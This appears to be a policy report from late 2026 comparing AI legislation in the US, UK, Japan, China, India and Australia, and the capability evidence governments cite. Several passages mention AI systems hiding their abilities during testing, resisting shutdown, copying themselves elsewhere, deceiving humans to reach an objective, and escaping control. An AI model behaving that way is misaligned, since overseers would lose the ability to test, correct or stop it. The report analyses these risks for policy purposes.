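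Much would depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted. An employee who approves several hundred experiments a day is formally overseeing them, but hardly in any useful sense. The draft lets CAISI set the level of oversight instead of fixing one in the statute, which is probably wise because companies' methods change so often. Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes".

A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.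 The statement supports the monitoring bill more directly than it supports SAFE, because it requests the means to slow down. The two bills would also work well together, since CAISI would struggle to choose sensible limits without measuring what AI systems can do.

### Slow regulators and captured ones

Critics of a power to block models worry that a regulator may be too slow to test a model properly, or that it may come to serve the industry or the president instead of the public.

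In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described a problem of speed in an earlier framework that required CAISI to evaluate models before release. The developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength depended on CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. Removing the deadline would protect the public but let a backlog stop the whole industry. This is a serious weakness for a licensing scheme like MONITOR's. CAISI's present budget is small, so any of the three bills would need substantial funding.

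FRONTIER and MONITOR would have independent organisations do the testing. Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that one of the most promising ideas was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. He compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

It is hard to keep evaluators independent when the companies they evaluate pay them, because an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The July FRONTIER Act at least provided a check by requiring Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the auditors remained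 independent.

Government testers, such as those in SAFE, do not depend on the developer for their next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. But it would still be subject to politics. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office.

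Under SAFE, the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would make the final decision to block a model. A president could use this power over the secretary to speed a favoured company's model to market or delay a rival's. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process", which should help a company that officials treat unfairly. It would do less to protect the public if officials approved a model they should have blocked. Publishing the evaluators' findings, except for details that would help an attacker, would partly address this because the secretary would have to overrule the evaluators publicly.

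### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that even a well-run regulator would act too late. Officials can withdraw an ordinary product after discovering a fault, but an AI system much more capable than its makers might hide its abilities during testing, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. If so, officials would be unable to stop it when they needed to, and the only safe time to act would be before anyone built it.

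Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made a similar argument when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he said that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, wrote the bill. The bill is separate from the MPs' and peers' request to Burnham but has the same aim.

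In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill on 23 September 2026. Sanders told reporters that if AI company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible consequences to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

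Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thinks the present course will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain, saying that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cerón Uribe's argument is arguably the better reason for a ban, because it does not require showing that disaster is probable.

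### What the two bans would forbid

The American bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system, and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Casar said that the pause would not cover all AI and that he was excited about medical uses.

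The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, with advice from a board of experts. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, it would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

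The two bills define superintelligence differently.

| | Sanders–Casar bill (United States) | Sobel's bill (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent human authorities |
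| Earlier stages | Ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Monitoring and restriction of precursors |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Large fines or imprisonment |
| Action abroad | Pursue international agreements and use export controls | Duty on the government to seek a global ban |

The American definition begins by comparing AI to people, and the word "matches" makes it very broad. AI that only equals human reasoning usually has a different name, artificial general intelligence. News accounts describe the final bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, which is narrower. Under either wording, a court would have to decide how many tasks make "a broad range", since today's models already outperform people at many tasks.

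The more immediate problem is that the list of precursors could extend the ban to models already in use. Roll Call reports that the precursors include an ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Pinsent Masons mentions recent disclosures by AI companies and AISI, including one about an AI tool that used deception to achieve its objective. If a single case of that kind were enough to trigger the ban, it could apply to existing models. The sponsors may want that, but it would be a far larger step than outlawing a technology that does not yet exist.

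Sobel's definition is based on what a system could do to the state rather than how it compares with people. This is closer to the danger he describes, and the definition would clearly exclude an ordinary chatbot. But a developer would still find it hard to prove that a system it had not yet built could not get round the authorities. The American bill's second test, on disempowering humanity, has the same difficulty.

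Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but the subject needed "a more measured approach". The sponsors plan to leave the details to the new department and its scientific advisers. Most safety laws work in a similar way, and this is reasonable for technical tests, but it is less satisfactory for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because people need to know beforehand what the law forbids.

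### The objection about China

Republican leaders' main objection is that the United States would fall behind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that "we cannot have a moratorium" because America would "lose our edge to China". He added that AI companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump told the United Nations a week later that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

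Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits, including a ban on superintelligence, with Chinese President Xi Jinping. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for a deal with Beijing on inspections and safety standards, but did not use it to argue for a ban.

When people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, Casar replied that companies do not get to rely on their own tolerance for risk "in any other industry". This answers the case for self-regulation, but not the worry that China could keep building while American laboratories waited. A stronger reply is that a country would gain nothing by building a superintelligence first if, as supporters of a ban believe, nobody could control it.

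Johnson's point is much weaker against the power to block, because a government that stopped one dangerous model would leave every other American project running. SAFE's limits on the pace of research are somewhere in between, and how much ground American developers lost would depend on where CAISI set those limits.

### Congress before and after the November elections

In mid-September neither party had a plan. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson thought warnings of human extinction were overstated. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but was unsure whether it would "get any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

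Other Republicans were more open to legislation, though not to a ban. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and suggested that Congress could write some of the industry's own rules into law. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Hawley said it would "firm up" testing that the administration was already doing informally. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a House Republican, and the Democrat Ted Lieu would go further by requiring a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

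Democrats were also divided. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, but some of his colleagues disliked her original bill because it overrode state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. In October she published her own framework on catastrophic risks.

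Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, which will change who decides which bills get a hearing. Cantwell would normally succeed Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Johnson will no longer control what reaches the House floor. The three bills that appeared or reappeared after the elections are stricter than the July FRONTIER Act. None of them has a provision overriding stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

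None of the three was close to passing in early December. SAFE was still a draft, and its sponsors wanted comments on it. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass by 3 January lapses and has to be reintroduced. The new majority can hold hearings and votes, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The sponsors will therefore need either many Republican votes or a change of mind from Trump.

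The ban has the least chance of becoming law. Cappelletti reported in September that it faced "long odds". The Republican majority was one reason, but Democratic leaders have not adopted it either. Sobel's bill also has poor prospects because it comes from a backbencher and the British government has already rejected a ban. Maloy, whose name is on SAFE, is the only Republican so far to formally support a power to block models, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte.

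## Japan, China, India and Australia: promotion, targeted rules and existing law

At the start of 2026, none of these four countries had a statute aimed at the developers of the most capable models, although leaders in all four had called AI transformative. Japan had passed a law to promote AI, and China had written binding rules for one kind of service after another. India and Australia had decided to rely mainly on existing laws. Japan's position has changed most since then, and by late November its government was drafting penalties.

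### Japan's law to promote AI

In March 2023 a project team of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party wrote that "a new era of artificial intelligence has begun". Its draft, *AIホワイトペーパー* (2023), quoted an expert who compared events to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. A year later, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) announced a "Stage II" that nobody could predict accurately. The team wanted to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world, using voluntary measures and as little binding law as possible.

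Japan's government leaned towards strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. That February, four lawyers and a professor working with the party's team outlined a law for developers of frontier models in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), noting that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to regulate such models. But by December, Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reports, a government panel was warning that too much regulation could hold back innovation. It recommended legal rules only where officials could not expect companies to act voluntarily. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill on that basis.

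The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. An official outline published by Japanese Law Translation gives two reasons for the act: "Japan is lagging behind in AI development and use", and many citizens are concerned about AI. Article 1 calls AI "a fundamental technology for the development of Japan's economy and society". On that view, a country that is slow to adopt AI risks falling behind in every industry, and Japan's legislators worried more about adopting it too slowly than too quickly. As in South Korea, they addressed public concern partly because people who distrust a technology are slow to use it.

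Most of the Act therefore deals with the government's own structure and duties. It requires a national AI plan and creates an AI headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister joins. Article 16 directs the government to gather information on AI research and use, and to analyse cases where improper use has violated people's rights. Officials can then offer companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with government policy.

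Suppose fraudsters use a company's voice-cloning tool to rob pensioners. Officials can study the case, ask the company how the tool works and advise it to add safeguards. The Act provides no penalty if the company ignores them, although the police can still prosecute the fraudsters.

Legislators left out penalties because they expected criminal law and industry-specific laws to deal with most harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the act an "innovation-first" blueprint. The law was a sensible first one for a country whose main problem was slow adoption, as long as companies answered the government's questions.

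### Japan's turn towards binding duties

In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group disclosed that certain businesses, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). This refusal is the best evidence from Japan against relying on voluntary disclosure, because it was reported by a government that had tried that approach in good faith.

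In June the Japanese government published a draft revision of its AI plan, only about six months after adopting the original. With advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, the government highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The working group began reviewing the law on 28 October. Three of the group's seven members had helped write the 2024 sketch of a law for frontier developers.

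At the first meeting, members said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not others. They questioned whether officials could use it before anyone's rights had been violated, which matters for preventing a disaster. They also noted that industry-specific statutes mostly govern the use of AI rather than its development or testing. But some members warned against treating every AI problem as a matter for AI law, or leaving companies unsure whether the rules applied to them.

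日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports that Japanese officials classified AI by whether a model exceeds a certain level of capability and whether it poses one of a few specified risks. They saw a strong need for new binding law only where both are true. The specified risks include cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and serious disruption from AI that behaves unexpectedly. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

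Under the outline of 18 November, the system would work as follows.

1. A provider of a sufficiently capable model takes measures to keep it safe.
2. If the model causes serious harm, the provider reports it. Officials can also demand information.
3. If the safety measures are inadequate, officials recommend changes and can then issue an order.
4. The provider faces a penalty if it fails to report or disobeys the authorities.

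The working group calls these penalties "indirect". A provider that took poor precautions would breach its duty but face no penalty for that alone. This is fair to companies while nobody can say exactly which precautions are adequate, since an order specifies what a company has to change. But officials may not know enough to issue an order until the harm has happened. Members also discussed emergency orders and direct penalties, which would address that problem.

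The working group heard from six AI companies. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules for frontier developers. Google warned against rigid regulation and opposed duties that apply before a company offers a model. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if foreign ones escaped the rules. The outline would cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan.

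On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, which ministers want to submit to the Diet soon, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. The fine would be small for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might deter executives from breaking the law. The outline of 18 November did not say how capable a model has to be before the duties apply.

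Japan still promotes AI development. In July its parliament eased limits on using personal data to develop AI while strengthening safeguards against misuse (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026). In late November a government council also began discussing which other regulations hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and it aims to make recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister in charge of the review, told the working group that debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. Japan is loosening rules that slow ordinary uses of AI while tightening them for a few very capable models.

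### China's rules, one service at a time

Chinese leaders described AI as a new stage long before ChatGPT. In 2018 Xi Jinping called it a strategic technology leading a new round of technological revolution and industrial change, and Chinese officials and lawyers have repeated the phrase since. Chambers' *Key Points of China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments* uses it to explain why lawmakers added AI to that law in 2025.

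Official Chinese documents also discuss the loss of human control over AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government called on the world to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In September 2024, a government-backed standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes a future risk that AI could replicate itself, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Few governments have described this danger so bluntly in an official document, but the framework is non-binding guidance.

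The binding rules deal with more immediate matters. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, wrote most of them with other ministries.

| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that can sway public opinion register their algorithms; users can turn off personal recommendations |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Providers verify users' identities and label realistic fake images, voices and video |
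| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Providers use lawful training data; services that can sway public opinion pass a security assessment and register |
| Measures on labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries a visible label or a hidden one in the file's data, often both; platforms check for them |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Nothing specific from companies; the state supports AI research and strengthens risk monitoring and supervision |

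The regulator can write such rules much faster than a legislature can pass a general law. It issued the deep synthesis provisions in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published draft rules on generative AI the following April and final ones in July. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, officials asked instead for effective measures to improve accuracy. The best argument for China's approach is that narrow rules can be introduced quickly and mistakes in them are relatively easy to correct.

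In practice, a company must register a general chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, so the process is close to licensing. But officials test for different risks from those that worry safety researchers in Europe or America. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass a test of its political answers and still be very good at hacking. The measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they might not cover an incident during internal testing. The EU's rules may have the same gap.

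For a time China also planned a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from the 2025 plan in favour of a looser promise to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. In October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes this as part of a shift towards rules for particular sectors.

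Some members of the committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for the new article because AI was developing so quickly, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The article covers support for research, algorithms, training data and computing power, as well as better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). Officials called the revision a "small incision", as A&O Shearman's *Key amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law* notes. The amendment raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), but the new Article 20 sets no test that a frontier model has to pass.

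The main domestic criticism comes from legal scholars who wanted the comprehensive law. In 2023, a group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky types. Scholars from several universities published another draft in March 2024. They argued that separate rules overlap and that an agency's regulations cannot settle basic questions such as who pays for harm. This criticism is strongest on frontier risk, because China's most serious warnings, about AI escaping human control, appear in documents that companies don't have to follow, unlike its binding rules on labels and recommendations.

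### India's decision not to write a separate law

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI was "very different from other technology milestones in human history" in its impact. Nine months later, his government decided that India did not need an AI law.

India reached that decision slowly. An advisory group set up a subcommittee on AI governance in 2023, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its draft in early 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In July the ministry appointed a new committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. It released the final guidelines on 5 November. A newspaper report carried by LexisNexis (2025) says the final guidelines differed significantly from the draft and took a "hands-off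 approach".

The committee concluded that India's existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could govern AI applications. It therefore considered a separate law "not needed given the current assessment of risks", as quoted by Nilesh Singit. It said this was its view "at this stage" and asked for timely and consistent enforcement of existing laws. One of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint".

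PIB, the Indian government's press office, presents the guidelines as a way to harness AI's "transformative potential" for inclusive development and global competitiveness. Hundreds of millions of Indians could benefit from a cheap AI tutor or medical adviser in their own language, and India has far fewer companies that train frontier models than the United States. Heavy legal duties on AI would therefore deprive India of some of those benefits, while the models that pose the gravest risks would mostly still come from abroad. This makes the argument for waiting to impose such duties stronger in India than in the United States.

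The guidelines still acknowledge serious risks, including loss of control, and give India's AI Safety Institute a role in research and testing. The committee also suggested reviewing parts of existing law, such as how the Information Technology Act of 2000 classifies AI systems. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, has denied that the guidelines let companies deploy high-risk AI without restriction, according to ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Prasada said the approach is based on risk and evidence.

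India has also made binding rules for one kind of harm, by amending its existing rules for online platforms instead of passing a new statute. The ministry was consulting on labels for AI-generated content while the committee was finishing its work. It brought the rules into force in February 2026 and gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to take down unlawful material after an official order.

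Digital-rights campaigners object that people have little protection when a company ignores voluntary measures. The slow rollout of India's data protection law supports their objection. Parliament passed the law in 2023, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025, days after the AI guidelines, and gave companies up to eighteen months to comply with the main duties. So when the committee said that existing laws could govern AI, one of the most important was not yet fully in force.

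### Australia's mandatory guardrails, proposed and dropped

Australia came closer to an AI law than India did. In January 2024, its Labor government concluded that the country's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" to respond to the distinct risks of AI. That September, Industry Minister Ed Husic published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings.

Australia's proposed guardrails would have applied to an AI system from design to use. Developers and organisations deploying AI would have had to assign responsibility for compliance, manage risks, check their data, test the system and ensure that a person could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, let those affected by a decision challenge it, share information along the supply chain, keep records and show that they complied. The paper proposed treating general-purpose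 models as high-risk because nobody can foresee all their uses. It left open whether Australia should amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a separate AI act.

After the May 2025 election, Husic lost his cabinet post and Tim Ayres became industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It urged ministers to pause the guardrails until they had checked existing laws for gaps, and to make AI-specific rules a last resort. Husic continued to call for an AI act from the backbench.

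Under its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, Australia would "continue to build on" its "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*) rather than pass a standalone AI act (MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*). Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted, while appearing to meet some union demands that workers be central to the introduction of AI. A new AI Safety Institute would test systems, monitor risks and share what it learned.

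According to the law firm Maddocks, the plan's reasoning is that existing laws are fit for purpose because they mostly apply whatever the technology, and that ministers can fill any gap a new risk exposes with a targeted reform. One advantage is that such laws do not need rewriting when the next model appears. Another is that a targeted reform spares companies with harmless products from paperwork meant for dangerous ones.

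The Australian government had said nearly the opposite less than two years earlier. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the plan a "major reversal". The laws had changed little in the meantime and the models had become more capable, so the reversal seems to have come more from ministers' view of what regulation would cost than from anything they learned about the law.

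Other critics said the plan left things out. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that it gives companies no specific guidance on how privacy, discrimination and consumer law apply to AI used in business records, and quoted the governance specialist Malcolm Thatcher as saying the government had "dropped the ball". An essay carried by QOSHE, *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025), called reliance on those laws "false hope". That goes too far for everyday harms, many of which Australian courts can already deal with. But Thatcher's complaint is hard to answer on guidance, because if ministers want companies to rely on existing laws, somebody has to explain how to apply them.

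### Which of the three claims each government accepts

The four governments largely agree that AI is transformative, though they usually mean AI in general rather than frontier models alone. They disagree mainly about the law.

| Government | A new stage? | A gap in existing law? | A national statute now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes, for grave risks from highly capable models | Yes: a promotion law since 2025, and a bill to add duties and penalties |
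| China | Yes, mainly as an industrial revolution | Yes, and the regulator fills gaps one at a time | No comprehensive law; one AI article in the Cybersecurity Law |
| India | Yes, in Modi's words | Only limited ones, at the present level of risk | No |
| Australia | Transformative, but with little official emphasis on a break with the past | A serious one in 2024; since December 2025, none that needs a general AI law | No |

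India and Australia both left themselves room to legislate if the risks grow. Neither said how much evidence would be enough.

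## Is advanced AI a new stage? The evidence governments cite

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it thinks has changed. It might see a jump, with a model far better than the earlier trend predicted. It might see steady progress fast enough to give models a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided. Or it might see a new kind of behaviour, such as AI agents working around the limits their operators set.

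Sudden jumps in ability, steady progress and new behaviour each call for a different law. If models improve in jumps, test results from one model are a poor guide to the next, so officials need to test every new model before release and be able to act within days. If progress follows a steady trend, a legislature can anticipate when models will reach a dangerous level of capability and write duties that begin when a model reaches it. New behaviour calls for rules on containing models, monitoring them and reporting incidents, and those rules would have to cover models still in testing.

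If the trend holds steady, the doubling time determines how long a legislature has to act. Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 32 hours, and the best model today can complete one-hour tasks. Reaching 32 hours would take five doublings. At eight months per doubling, the figure in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that would take 40 months. At 4.7 months, which AISI estimated for hacking tasks in February 2026, it would take less than two years.

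Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can call a model a big leap or a small step without a scale whose units are all the same size, like degrees on a thermometer. No such scale exists for AI. A test score can jump because many of the test's questions happen to be about equally difficult.

### Hacking tasks

AISI's figure comes from a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. The institute rates each task by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It then uses each model's results to calculate the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that was 16 minutes.

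AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, with help from ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus used a success rate of 50 per cent, so its task lengths are not comparable with AISI's, but the doubling times are similar.

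Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI does not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and its test cannot settle this. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test cannot measure how much longer a task it might complete. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million in other tests, and thinks the newest models would improve with even more.

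Those other tests are closer to a real attack. AISI builds simulated company networks and gives the model a foothold inside. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second, previously unbeaten network in three of ten. If the danger line is an unaided attack on a small company's network, models have crossed it, at least when the network has no active defences, as in AISI's simulations. But Narayan told Parliament that every organisation affected by the summer's escapes had met its own country's cyber security standards, so ordinary defences are evidently not always enough.

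### Longer software tasks

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, applies a similar method to software work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task of length *t* is

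1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the model's "time horizon" and β measures how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon is therefore the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is too unreliable for most employers. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would reach AISI's standard of 80 per cent only on tasks shorter than about seven hours.

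In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in its previous set took eight hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could more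 than double or halve the horizons. The doubling time could also be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

One statistical objection is that doublings of the time horizon do not all represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, and that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens any argument based on one smooth trend across the whole curve, and suggests that recent doublings represent more improvement than early ones.

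The larger limitation is that the headline figure covers work a computer can check, which developers can train models to do by rewarding correct answers. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks too. METR rated the test designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it, though nobody can yet give a doubling time for tasks that need judgement.

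### Whether progress jumped or sped up

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests whether AI capabilities jumped, began improving faster, or both. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures of capability, then checked which curve best predicted the later results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and began to appear in late 2024. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so these three measures showed both a jump and a faster trend.

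The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated in those fields, but weak evidence that it did so in AI generally.

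METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to three times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but the data look like a faster trend once Anthropic's internal models are included. A government that can test only released models might therefore misjudge which kind of change it faces and pass a law that doesn't suit it.

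Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence on this subject is thinnest for recursive self-improvement, which Andy Burnham said had come a lot closer.

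### Unfamiliar puzzles

The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently AI can learn something new, whereas AISI and METR mostly test skills that developers have trained into their models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
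|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

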